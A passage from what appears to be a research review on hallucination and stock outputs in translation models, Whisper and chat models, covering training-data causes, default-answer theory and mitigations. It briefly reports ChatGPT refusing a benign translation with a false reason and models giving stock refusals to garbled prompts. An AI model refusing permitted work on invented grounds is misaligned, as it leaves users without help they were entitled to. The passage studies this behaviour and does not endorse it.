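In one pattern of wrong training pairs, each of 21 source sentences appeared 1,000 times, every time with a different unrelated translation. When a German-to-English model trained with these pairs received the 21 sentences, it produced oscillatory output for 16 of them. In another pattern, each of 21 target sentences appeared 1,000 times, every time with a different unrelated source. For 8 of 21 test sentences whose source side was new to it, a model trained with these pairs returned an exact copy of a sentence from its training data. For example, it translated a remark about avoiding an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". A model trained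 without the wrong pairs neither produced oscillatory output nor copied training sentences.

The effects were weaker from English to German, with 10 oscillatory outputs and 2 copies out of 21. Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem. On BLEU's 100-point scale, the German-to-English model scored 33.65 without wrong pairs, 34.03 with the first pattern and 33.26 with the second.

The evidence about loops is narrow because the looping model was tested on the same sentences that had contradictory translations in its training data. The loops hardly spread to other sentences. When Raunak and colleagues had models retranslate the 160,000 clean training sentences, their rule for detecting repeated phrases flagged 24 translations from the model trained with contradictory pairs and 17 from the model trained without any.

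Given a million new English sentences, the model trained on repeated targets produced 176,184 translations that it also gave for at least one other sentence, compared with 67 for the model trained on contradictory pairs. A training set that pairs the same text with many unrelated inputs can therefore teach a model to produce that text for new inputs too.

Adding a single word can also make a model fail on a sentence it has memorised. Raunak and colleagues trained ten models on different subsets of the data and looked for sentences that a model translated well only if it had trained on them. They took the 100 most extreme cases and put each of 30 common words at the start. At least one of the words triggered a hallucination for 51 of these memorised sentences, but for only 1 of 100 other sentences. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 when they measured memorisation by exact matches. Perhaps a model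 produces a memorised translation only when it recognises the whole sentence, which one extra word can prevent.

### Larger translation models

Larger models rarely hallucinate because of a typo. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested the M2M-100 family, which covers 100 languages and has up to 12 billion parameters. They used the same three perturbations as Xu and colleagues. For languages with little training data, each model hallucinated on less than 0.3% of the altered sentences on average. For the five languages with the most data, the M2M models never did. The test used only sentences that every model had already translated fairly well, so these figures leave out difficult text.

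On unaltered sentences, models hallucinated far more often in languages with little training data. Between English and these languages, the smallest M2M model hallucinated on an average of 15.2% of sentences and the largest on 11.2%. The medians were only 2.9% and 2.2%, so a few language pairs account for much of the average. Detached translations were more common where training data was scarce, while loops were the main failure where it was plentiful.

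The clearest natural case of copied training text comes from the same models. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language. The same toxic sentences appeared across different source sentences and models, and Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches in the web data used to build the training set.

They also tested ChatGPT in March 2023. When a small perturbation broke its translations, the output was often in the wrong language, included extra text or was a refusal. One refusal gave the reason that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. ChatGPT never produced the character loops that were common in the M2M models' output. Repeating the request usually produced a proper translation, so most of these failures depended on a random choice during decoding.

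### Whisper on recordings without speech

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, has the same encoder-decoder design but takes sound instead of text as its source. It processes audio in 30-second windows and pads shorter clips with silence. The decoder estimates the probability that a window contains no speech, and the standard software uses this estimate to discard some transcripts.

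The largest test of Whisper on audio without speech is in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, after removing any clip whose tags mentioned speech, singing or music. Whisper produced words or numbers for 121,378 of the clips (40.3%). Of these outputs, 11,049 (9.1%) contained a repetition loop.

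After removing the repetitions, Barański and colleagues were left with 41,231 distinct texts. Only 1,270 of them, about 3%, appeared more than once, but those 1,270 accounted for 67.08% of all the hallucinations. This works out at roughly 81,400 outputs, or 64 per recurring text on average. The distribution is even more uneven than that average suggests:

| Text | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|
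| thank you | 24.76% |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| so | 3.80% |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| the | 2.50% |
| you | 2.24% |
| oh | 1.83% |

Two phrases make up 35% of the outputs, and ten make up half. This is strong evidence of stock output, but a third of the outputs were texts that appeared only once.

Some of those may not be hallucinations. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, merged this list with three others and found that most of the texts seen only once were fragments of five words or more. One describes a vehicle's mileage and engine, and reads like real speech from a car video that the tags had missed. If such cases are common, the true share of stock phrases is higher than 67%.

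The 40.3% is also specific to one set-up. When Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 42 clips of room noise, the model wrote words for 61.9% of them and produced some output, even if only a full stop, for all 42. It wrote words for 97.0% of 600 music clips. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of street sounds, *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 99.97% for large-v3. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports 76.08% for the same model and dataset, counting only text that remained after Whisper's no-speech filter.

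The most common hallucination also differs between tests. In the *Calm-Whisper* test, the model transcribed 55.2% of the clips as the single word "so", which made up less than 4% of the hallucinations in the larger test.

*Calm-Whisper* also gives a reason to suspect the decoder. Conformer-CTC, a different type of recogniser, wrote text on only 13.52% of the street sounds. A CTC system labels each short slice of audio with a piece of text or a blank, so an empty output is routine for it, and it has no decoder that continues its own earlier text. Whisper and Conformer-CTC also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design.

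Newer recognisers have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four recent systems, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 36% of a set of noise recordings.

### Do the stock phrases come from subtitles?

Barański and colleagues attribute many of the common phrases to training on video transcripts, and the phrases themselves are good evidence for this. They include "subtitles by the amara org community", which credits a group of volunteer subtitlers, and a greeting to viewers of a channel. Zolkepli lists the Malay for "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued". *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports a German subtitle credit at the end of a transcribed conversation.

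A plausible explanation is that videos often end with music or silence while the subtitles show a credit or thank the viewer. Training on many such videos would pair the same few sentences with many different sounds that contain no speech. The same pattern of wrong pairs led Raunak and colleagues' translation models to copy.

But nobody has traced Whisper's phrases to particular training files, as Guerreiro and colleagues did for the toxic translations, and OpenAI has not published the training data. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) makes a weaker argument, citing reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4. Those reports are about what Whisper transcribed and don't establish what it was trained on.

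The subtitle explanation also covers only part of the list. Subtitles very probably explain the credits and the thanks to viewers, but the phrases in the table that mention watching, together with the Amara credit, make up about 13% of the hallucinations. "Thank you" could come from the end of a video or from elsewhere. "So", "the" and "oh" are common words, and a general tendency to fall back on frequent text explains them at least as well as subtitles do.

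### Clip length and real speech

The length of a clip affects how often Whisper hallucinates more than the type of sound does. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 recordings to fixed lengths and checked how often Whisper's output was one of the 30 most common hallucinations. The last two columns of this table are shares of all clips, calculated by multiplying their figures.

| Clip length | Clips with text | One of the 30 common texts | Any other text |
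|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 43.9% | 8.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 13.0% | 14.4% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 52.7% | 9.6% |

Nearly all the variation across clip lengths is in the stock phrases, which appear in about 5% to 53% of clips, while other text appears in 6% to 14%. The same recording often led to different text at different lengths. It is unclear why 10-second clips do so well. Barański and colleagues point out that Whisper's software applies extra rules to recordings longer than its 30-second window, but this can't explain the high rate at one second.

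The kind of failure also depends on whether the recording contains any speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 spoken sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly and added sounds before or after them. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the recordings with one second of added sound and in 44.5% with 30 seconds. Across all lengths, loops occurred in 80.3% of the detected cases, compared with 9.1% when there was no speech. When they added silence instead of sounds, loops fell to 34.1% and stock phrases rose from 21.6% to 67.5%. Loops may be more common with speech because Whisper can repeat the sentence it has just transcribed, but that does not explain why added sounds and silence give different results. Their detector finds only loops and listed stock phrases, so these figures exclude fluent new text.

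Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper can add fluent, invented text to transcripts of ordinary speech. They tested it on 13,140 recorded segments, averaging about ten seconds, from interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder caused by brain injury) and a control group. Transcripts of 1.4% of the segments contained invented text. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the transcript continued with a recipe involving softened butter in a mixing bowl. The next run on the same recording produced text about sticks dipped in egg wash. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up medical condition or a false web address.

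The invented text looks this varied partly because of how Koenecke and colleagues searched for it. They ran every segment twice, in April and May 2023, and examined the segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens. They would have missed a stock phrase that came out the same way both times, so, as they acknowledge, their count is too low.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the control group's. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that long pauses are responsible, since a recording with more pauses has more background noise for Whisper to transcribe. Pauses took up 41% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia and 15% of the control group's. Within each group, though, the recordings with invented text had only slightly more pause time than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia).

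In their statistical model, ten percentage points more silence raised the odds of invented text by about 10%, while ten more spoken words raised them by about 75%. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by the same group, used longer recordings and found a stronger link with silence, equivalent to about 24% higher odds for ten percentage points more silence. Pauses probably contribute, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

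Whisper improved during this period. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments that had caused hallucinations in the spring, and only 12 still did. Chance alone cannot explain the drop, because 83% of the spring transcripts of those segments had contained invented text. The same segments caused no comparable errors in services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. This comparison is biased against Whisper because the segments were chosen from its failures. But Mei and colleagues, who did not start from known Whisper failures, also found hallucinations only in Whisper, in at least 0.9% of segments. Their transcripts date from October 2023, so they don't show how current versions of any of these services perform.

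### Removing the invented text

Many hallucinations are the same few phrases, so an obvious remedy is to delete those phrases from the transcript. Barański and colleagues built a list for this purpose, containing texts that appeared more than four times in their test and are improbable in ordinary English. The second condition excludes "thank you" and "so", which are among Whisper's most frequent hallucinations, because people also say them in real speech.

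They tested the filter on speech with added sounds. Without it, the word error rate was 104.8%, which can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors. Removing loops and listed phrases cut the rate to 17.1%. A *voice activity detector*, a separate program that removes the parts of a recording without speech before Whisper receives it, cut the rate to 8.0%. Using both cut it to 6.5%. The filter also reduced the number of detected hallucinations to zero, but this was inevitable because the hallucination detector used the same list.

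Deleting listed phrases works less well when any remaining text counts as a failure. The list Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala made from 1,200 clips lowered the hallucination rate on street sounds only from 76.08% to 75.41%. A longer list would do better, but Zolkepli's 40,891 phrases in 100 languages exactly match only 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on 4,421 real recordings without speech. About a fifth of the outputs on recordings with speech also match the list, so always deleting listed phrases would remove real speech. Zolkepli concludes that such a list is useful only after another method has established that nobody is speaking.

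Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder's activations instead. They took clips without speech and recorded activations from two groups, one for which Whisper had invented text and one for which it had correctly written nothing. They paired clips from the two groups, subtracted the activations, and found the few directions that accounted for most of the differences. While Whisper runs, their method removes whatever part of the activations lies along those directions:

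$$h' = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one token at one layer, the rows of $B$ are the chosen directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that part to remove. For large-v3, they removed all of it ($\alpha = 1$) at layer 28 of the decoder, using only 4 directions in a 1,280-dimensional space.

The hallucination rate fell from 31.31% to 2.44%, averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three collections of sounds. The directions came from only one of the collections and still worked on the others, so they don't depend on particular sounds. But the method also made transcription less accurate. On clear audiobook recordings, large-v3's word error rate rose from 4.06% to 12.95%, and it discarded 10.50% of them as silence. A gentler version, which applies the change only when Whisper already assigns at least a 5% probability to there being no speech, discarded 2.86%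 of the recordings and had an average hallucination rate of 3.74% across the three sizes.

The chosen directions seem to have more effect on whether Whisper writes anything than on what it writes. Removing them raises Whisper's estimated probability that there is no speech, and its standard filter then discards the text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found relevant information in the encoder as well, and cut large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33% by changing the encoder's activations. Judging by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's results, a voice activity detector looks like the better choice for practical use. With large-v3, it left a hallucination rate of 5.24%, compared with 4.09% for the gentler version of their method, but it discarded no audiobook recordings.

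A model that writes nothing when given noise may have become less likely to write anything, even when there is speech. One Malay version of Whisper, trained on extra recordings without speech, wrote words on only 16.7% of Zolkepli's room-noise clips. But it recovered just 41.1% of the stock phrases when synthetic voices spoke them, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 on both silent recordings and synthetic recordings of the phrases. The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. However, it still wrote words on 47.8% of the real recordings without speech, and its average error across 58 languages rose by about a third.

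### What carries over to chat models

Whisper is much easier to score than a chat model because the correct transcript of silence is empty, so any text is an error. Counting non-empty replies would be useless for a chat model, since some replies to a meaningless string are reasonable. Whisper's remedies also depend on silence having only one correct transcript. A voice activity detector can identify recordings with nothing to transcribe, but many damaged prompts still contain part of a request. Filtering out a list of stock phrases is even less suitable for a chat model, because the same refusal can be right for one prompt and wrong for another.

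The link between training data and stock output is more likely to carry over. Raunak and colleagues created this link deliberately, and Guerreiro and colleagues traced a natural case to its source. A chat model's post-training data includes refusals and requests for clarification in response to many different prompts, so one would expect the model to produce these phrases when it can interpret little of the input. ChatGPT's refusals to translate and the stock refusals Maddula saw in response to encoded requests both fit this expectation, although nobody has traced either to particular training examples.

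Even a precise count of one model's failure types on one kind of input probably does not predict the proportions for other models or inputs. Loops rose from about a tenth of Whisper's detected failures to about four fifths when the noise came with a spoken sentence, and ChatGPT produced none of the character loops that were common in dedicated translation models.

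## Why networks fall back on default answers for unfamiliar inputs

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) hypothesise that a network's predictions move towards a default as inputs become less like the training data. This default, which they call the *optimal constant solution*, is the best answer the network could give if it had to give the same one to every input. It depends only on the labels in the training data and on how training penalises errors. If language models behave this way too, very different kinds of damage could lead to the same output, because each removes the information that normally moves the output away from the default.

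For $N$ training labels $y_i$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the penalty that training tries to reduce), the optimal constant solution is

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

The inputs do not appear in the formula. Language models and most classifiers train with *cross-entropy* loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If label $j$ makes up a fraction $p_j$ of the training data and the network always gives it probability $q_j$, the average loss is

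$$-\sum_j p_j \log q_j = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j + \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is never negative and is zero only when $q_j = p_j$ for every label, so the optimal constant solution is to predict the label frequencies. For photos that are 70% cats and 30% dogs, always answering "70% cat, 30% dog" gives an average loss of 0.61. An even split gives 0.69, and "90% cat, 10% dog" gives 0.76.

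Under squared-error loss, the best constant prediction is the average label, so a network that falls back on it can default to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action on photos from ten equally common classes. A correct label received a reward of +1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so its average reward is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$. The best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for each of the ten classes and 0 for abstaining, and a network that falls back on it will abstain. An ordinary classifier doesn't learn this default, because "abstain" is never the correct label in its training data. On four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while the ordinary classifiers almost never did.

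### Evidence from eight datasets

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on eight datasets. Seven contain images, including everyday photos, skin lesions and faces labelled by age. The eighth contains Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photos, sketches, blurred faces, and reviews by customers who did not appear in the training data.

A simple second classifier, trained to tell the training data from the test data, was used to measure unfamiliarity. Its average confidence that test items came from the test set is the *OOD score*, which is 0.5 when the two sets look identical and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the optimal constant solution. A known weakness of the score is that it measures how different the test data is, not how difficult. For example, a test set of only the red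 cars from the training data would score high, although the network would handle it well.

When all classes are equally common, the optimal constant solution assigns them equal probabilities. A network whose outputs merely got weaker would drift towards the same probabilities, so this case can't distinguish the two explanations. Networks that predict a number and a margin of error provide a better test. Their predicted margin grew as the images became less familiar, as expected if networks fall back on the optimal constant solution. Weaker outputs alone would not explain this growth.

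The evidence from text is thin. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the default.

### How the signal shrinks

Each layer of a typical network multiplies its incoming activations by a matrix of weights, adds constants called *biases*, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Kang and colleagues attribute the default answers to the balance between the weighted activations, which depend on the input, and the biases, which do not.

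Training adjusts the weights to respond to the limited set of directions that the activations of training inputs usually take. The activations of an unfamiliar input overlap less with these directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives a smaller result. For example, with a weight vector of $(1, 0)$ and a bias of 0.5, a familiar input with activations $(4, 0)$ gives $4 + 0.5 = 4.5$. An unfamiliar input with activations $(0.4, 4)$, which have about the same overall size, gives $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$. The bias supplies a ninth of the first output and more than half of the second. This loss of signal builds up over the layers until the biases largely determine the output.

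Kang and colleagues measured each part of this process in small networks, using rotated handwritten digits and noisy photos. In the later layers, the overlap and the size of the signal both fell as the distortion increased. They also calculated that with no signal in a late layer, the network's output would be close to the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, showed similar trends. The biases may encode the default answer because networks learn it first. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) found that networks move towards the optimal constant solution early in training, and that the bias terms drive this.

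The mathematical proof covers much less than the experiments. It applies to networks with two classes, no biases and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, and it assumes infinitely small training steps. Under these conditions, training a network that is deeper and wider than the task requires leads to weights that respond to nearly a single direction in each layer. If an input's activations have little component along this direction in any layer, the output is small. The proof doesn't show that this usually happens with unfamiliar inputs, but the measurements support that assumption. In a separate result for networks with one bias at the end, the bias matches the optimal constant solution only if the training examples closest to the class boundary have the same mix of labels as the rest.

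Some unfamiliar inputs move predictions away from the default. *Adversarial* inputs contain small changes calculated to cause errors, and for handwritten digits they led to larger activations and to predictions further from the optimal constant solution. Random noise can also have this effect. When Kang and colleagues added impulse noise (random extreme pixels) to photos of faces, an age-estimating network predicted higher ages, perhaps because it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same photos moved predictions towards the default. Damage that resembles a meaningful feature can thus produce a specific error, which may also explain why Cyrillic look-alike letters in English requests made Llama models write Cyrillic.

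An older result seems to contradict the hypothesis. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Beyond the outermost bend in its function, such a network continues in a straight line, so multiplying an input by ever larger numbers makes the output grow without limit. The two results are probably compatible, because a noisy photo is unfamiliar without having larger values. Text inputs cannot be scaled up this way either, since each token enters the model as a fixed list of numbers.

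### Does the mechanism apply to language models?

The shrinking-signal mechanism cannot apply unchanged to current language models. Llama models have no bias terms in their layers, and they rescale the final activations before computing probabilities, so shrinking the signal uniformly would not change the output. Something else would have to act as the constant part, possibly the formatting around every user message in a chat, which is the same whatever the user writes.

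Attention can also produce default answers. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that make predictions about a row in a table from a set of labelled example rows. It assumes that when a row is very far from the examples, attention spreads almost equally over all of them, whatever the row contains. The model then averages the examples and gives the same prediction for every such row. The proof concerns a related architecture, and nobody has checked whether its assumption holds for damaged prompts.

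*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest measurements in language models, the share of the last layer's total squared activation that comes from the largest 10% of activations. In Qwen2.5 models, this share rose with harder maths problems, more answer options, longer contexts, and contexts that contradicted what the model had learned. Unfamiliar inputs therefore change the final activations in a regular way on average, though the effect is noisy for individual questions. But halving every activation would leave the share unchanged, so the measure cannot detect a shrinking signal.

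### How fine-tuning sets the default

A language model already has a great deal of knowledge before developers *fine-tune* it, meaning that they train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that the default comes from only one part of this dataset, the examples that require knowledge the pretrained model lacks. For familiar examples, fine-tuning can connect the question to something the model has learned. For unfamiliar ones, the model can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually have:

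$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

This is the earlier formula restricted to the unfamiliar examples $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$, where $s_i$ is the target answer or the reward function for example $i$.

They tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on different datasets of exam questions with four options, A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%, a fairly loose criterion. In the first dataset, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards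 an even guess over all four letters, and the second towards half B and half C.

A trivia experiment showed that a model's default answer depends on which training questions have that answer as their target, as well as on how often it appears. A model fine-tuned only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A second model, fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, increasingly gave that answer instead. A third was trained with just as many "I don't know" targets, but they were assigned to random questions, and familiarity did not affect how often it gave that answer.

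Rewards can also set the default answer. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that receive high rewards. The table compares the two reward schemes for the exam questions with the earlier image task. The last column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. This threshold is $(a+c)/(r+c)$, where the reward is $r$ for a right answer, $-c$ for a wrong one and $a$ for abstaining.

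| Task | Right / wrong / abstain | Average for a blind guess | Best blind action | Answer if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 10 classes | +1 / −4 / 0 | −3.5 | Abstain | 80% |
| Exam, 4 options | +2 / −3 / −3 | −1.75 | Guess | 0% |
| Exam, 4 options | +2 / −3 / 0 | −1.75 | Abstain | 60% |

On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the first exam scheme increasingly guessed, while the model trained with the second increasingly abstained. The trivia questions gave the same result. Rewards can therefore control when a model abstains. But Kang and colleagues started the reinforcement learning from models they had already trained to abstain on 40% to 50% of questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewards could teach abstention to a model that never abstains.

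Later training methods use the same principle. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, so a developer can choose $\lambda$ to set the confidence threshold for answering, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *TruthRL* (2025) sets $\lambda = 1$ and compares a group of sampled responses to the same question. If the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average and become more likely. According to *KARL* (2026), such groups dominate the training signal for abstention early on, and can push a model into an irreversible "abstention trap" before it has explored correct answers. A model in that trap would give a stock response even to questions it could have learned to answer.

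### Stock refusals as trained defaults

All of these test questions were readable, but the model lacked the knowledge to answer them. Kang and colleagues deliberately excluded inputs that look unlike the fine-tuning data, for which they expect nonsensical responses. Applying their results to garbled prompts is therefore an extrapolation, but it gives a simple explanation of stock refusals, which post-training pairs with many different prompts. When a model can extract almost nothing from a prompt, a stock refusal may be the best answer it can give without relying on the prompt's content, just as "I don't know" was for unfamiliar trivia. Whisper's stock phrases would be the same kind of default, and the refusals that some models produce after reading their own output for a long time might be too.

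If this is right, models without such training should rarely answer unfamiliar questions with phrases such as "I don't know" or "perhaps". *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) counted these phrases in the output of models that had no post-training on human feedback. English GPT-2 models used them in about 4% of responses to both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and no Japanese model used them in more than 0.7% of responses to either. A model trained on Classical Chinese used them more often for familiar questions (8.3%) than for unfamiliar ones (3.5%). These models are very small by current standards, but the results fit the view that abstention has to be trained in.

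The default also differs between models with different post-training, as this explanation predicts. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked small models about events after their training data ended. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions it failed to answer correctly and gave wrong answers to the rest. Qwen3-1.7B refused only 37% of the questions it failed. Meta's documentation for Llama 3 describes a post-training stage that creates refusals for questions the model gets confidently wrong, and Kazei found no equivalent in the documentation for Qwen3. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove that post-training caused the difference.

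Qwen's refusals also seem to depend on a surface cue. It refused 147 questions about recent events, nearly all of which named a year, but none of the 156 older questions it got wrong. A trained default may therefore appear only when a prompt resembles those paired with refusals in training. A prompt garbled beyond recognition may not resemble them, and the model would then fall back on some other response.

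Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a group of internal components in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that is active by default and leads the model to state that it has too little information to answer. When a question names someone the model has learned about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other components suppress this response. Sometimes they also suppress it for a name that the model recognises but has no facts about, and the model then invents an answer. On this account, a garbled prompt should leave the refusal in place because it contains few recognisable names.

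Stock refusals sometimes cite a content policy even when the prompt is mostly gibberish. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds share an internal signal, and that the features specific to each type emerge sharply only in the final layers. A garbled prompt might activate the shared signal but contain too little information for the model to select the right reason. This is speculative, because the study used carefully matched, readable prompts.

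Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which would be to repeat the trivia experiment and then give the fine-tuned models random strings or encoded requests. If the model trained to answer "I don't know" gave that response to these inputs, and the model trained on correct answers invented an answer, the case that training sets the default answer would be much stronger.

### From one answer to a whole response

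A classifier gives one answer per input, but a language model makes a new prediction for every token. If it ignored all its context, including its own output, the optimal constant solution would be the overall frequency of each token, and greedy decoding would repeat the most common token until the length limit. This doesn't explain the repetition loops that Eshra and colleagues recorded, which included lion emoji and a single Korean syllable. Those are surely not the most common tokens in training.

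It makes more sense to suppose that the model loses the prompt but can still use its own output. The best it can do then is to reproduce the distribution of whole responses in its training data, one token at a time:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose 20% of the training responses to unclear prompts are one fixed refusal, and the rest all differ, with no opening token shared by more than 5% of responses. Random sampling at temperature 1 will produce the refusal one time in five, and otherwise a fluent response that would suit some other prompt. Greedy decoding will produce the refusal every time, because its first token is the most probable. The same default can therefore appear as stock output or detached output, depending on the decoding rule. Maddula, who sampled responses randomly, saw both in response to encoded requests.

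In this example, the first token determines the whole response, but in real models it often doesn't. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and changed the model's activations once, just before the first output token, to favour openings such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". At the two strongest settings, 97% to 100% of responses began that way, but only 30% became refusals, and most of the others gave an answer. Supplying the opening words directly, without changing the activations, had about the same effect. However, the questions were readable, and an answer can follow that opening. A garbled prompt gives the model less of a question to answer, so an opening like "I'm sorry" might determine more of the response.

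Pushing the activations the other way on 30 questions the model had refused made it answer wrongly in up to 77% of cases and correctly only rarely. With the trained refusal removed, the model mostly fell back on an older default of guessing a plausible answer.

In longer texts, the default can be to give little detail rather than a fixed phrase. Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B to summarise films and books, with rewards for true facts and larger penalties for false ones. For *Sam and Friends*, an obscure title, this model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. The version without the reinforcement learning invented a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy.

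Responses to meaningless strings fit the idea of a single default less well. Eshra and colleagues describe models that recognised a prompt as unreadable, and often named a sensible response such as asking for clarification, but then kept generating. Some kept repeating that they were confused, and others invented a task and carried it out. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. They are still some evidence against the hypothesis, because a request for clarification in post-training data would normally end after a sentence or two, so a model that had fallen back on one should have stopped there.

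## Models asked for more facts than they know

A clean, readable prompt can also leave a model without usable information if it asks for more facts than exist. Ivgi and colleagues wrote such prompts and found that weaker models mostly repeat earlier items, while stronger models more often invent new ones. Their paper uses "hallucination" in the usual chatbot sense of a false statement.

They used four sets of prompts:

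- TriviaFacts has 95 questions with well-known answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Each prompt announces 25 items and starts a numbered list, although no true list has more than 15.
- Qampari has 100 list questions based on Wikipedia, such as manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami.
- FakeQampari takes the Qampari questions and replaces the subjects with invented ones, so no correct answer exists.
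- BioGeneration asks for biographies of 125 subjects, 25 from each of five levels of popularity.

The models came from four open families released in 2023 and 2024: Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Several generations of models have since replaced them. Pythia gives the cleanest comparison across sizes, because its eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same data. Its developers also published saved copies from many points during training. Ivgi and colleagues used greedy decoding for most experiments, so that random sampling could not cause the failures.

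A program split each list into items. It labelled the first appearance of an item as correct or hallucinated, and every later appearance as a repetition, whether or not the item was true. If a model stopped early or moved to another topic, the program counted the remaining places on the list as missing. In a manual check, this procedure was right in over 95% of cases.

### The effect of size and training

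Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers on TriviaFacts, but they also hallucinated more and repeated themselves less. The OLMo and Llama 2 families showed the same trend. When the prompt no longer required 25 items, the trend persisted, with repetitions falling from 16.4 per list in the smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in the larger ones and hallucinations rising from 2.9 to 6.2.

Longer training had a similar effect. Early in training, after 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated itself. With more training, it gave more correct answers and more false ones. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also reduced repetitions and increased hallucinations on average.

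Hallucinations made up about 15% of answers about the invented subjects in models with fewer than one billion parameters and over 30% in larger ones, and no Pythia model abstained.

Every answer about an invented subject is false, including the repeated ones. Suppose one model invents a manga title and writes it 25 times, while another invents 25 different titles. Both lists are entirely false, but under the labelling rule the first has one hallucination and 24 repetitions (4% hallucinated) and the second has 25 hallucinations (100%). The rise from 15% to 30% therefore measures how varied the false answers are, and doesn't show that larger models give more of them in total. A plausible reason for the trend is that a stronger model has more candidates that fit the list, so it takes longer to run out of new ones.

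The results were similar when models wrote biographies instead of lists. Larger Pythia models wrote more separate claims about very obscure people, and more of those claims were false.

### Random sampling and permission to stop

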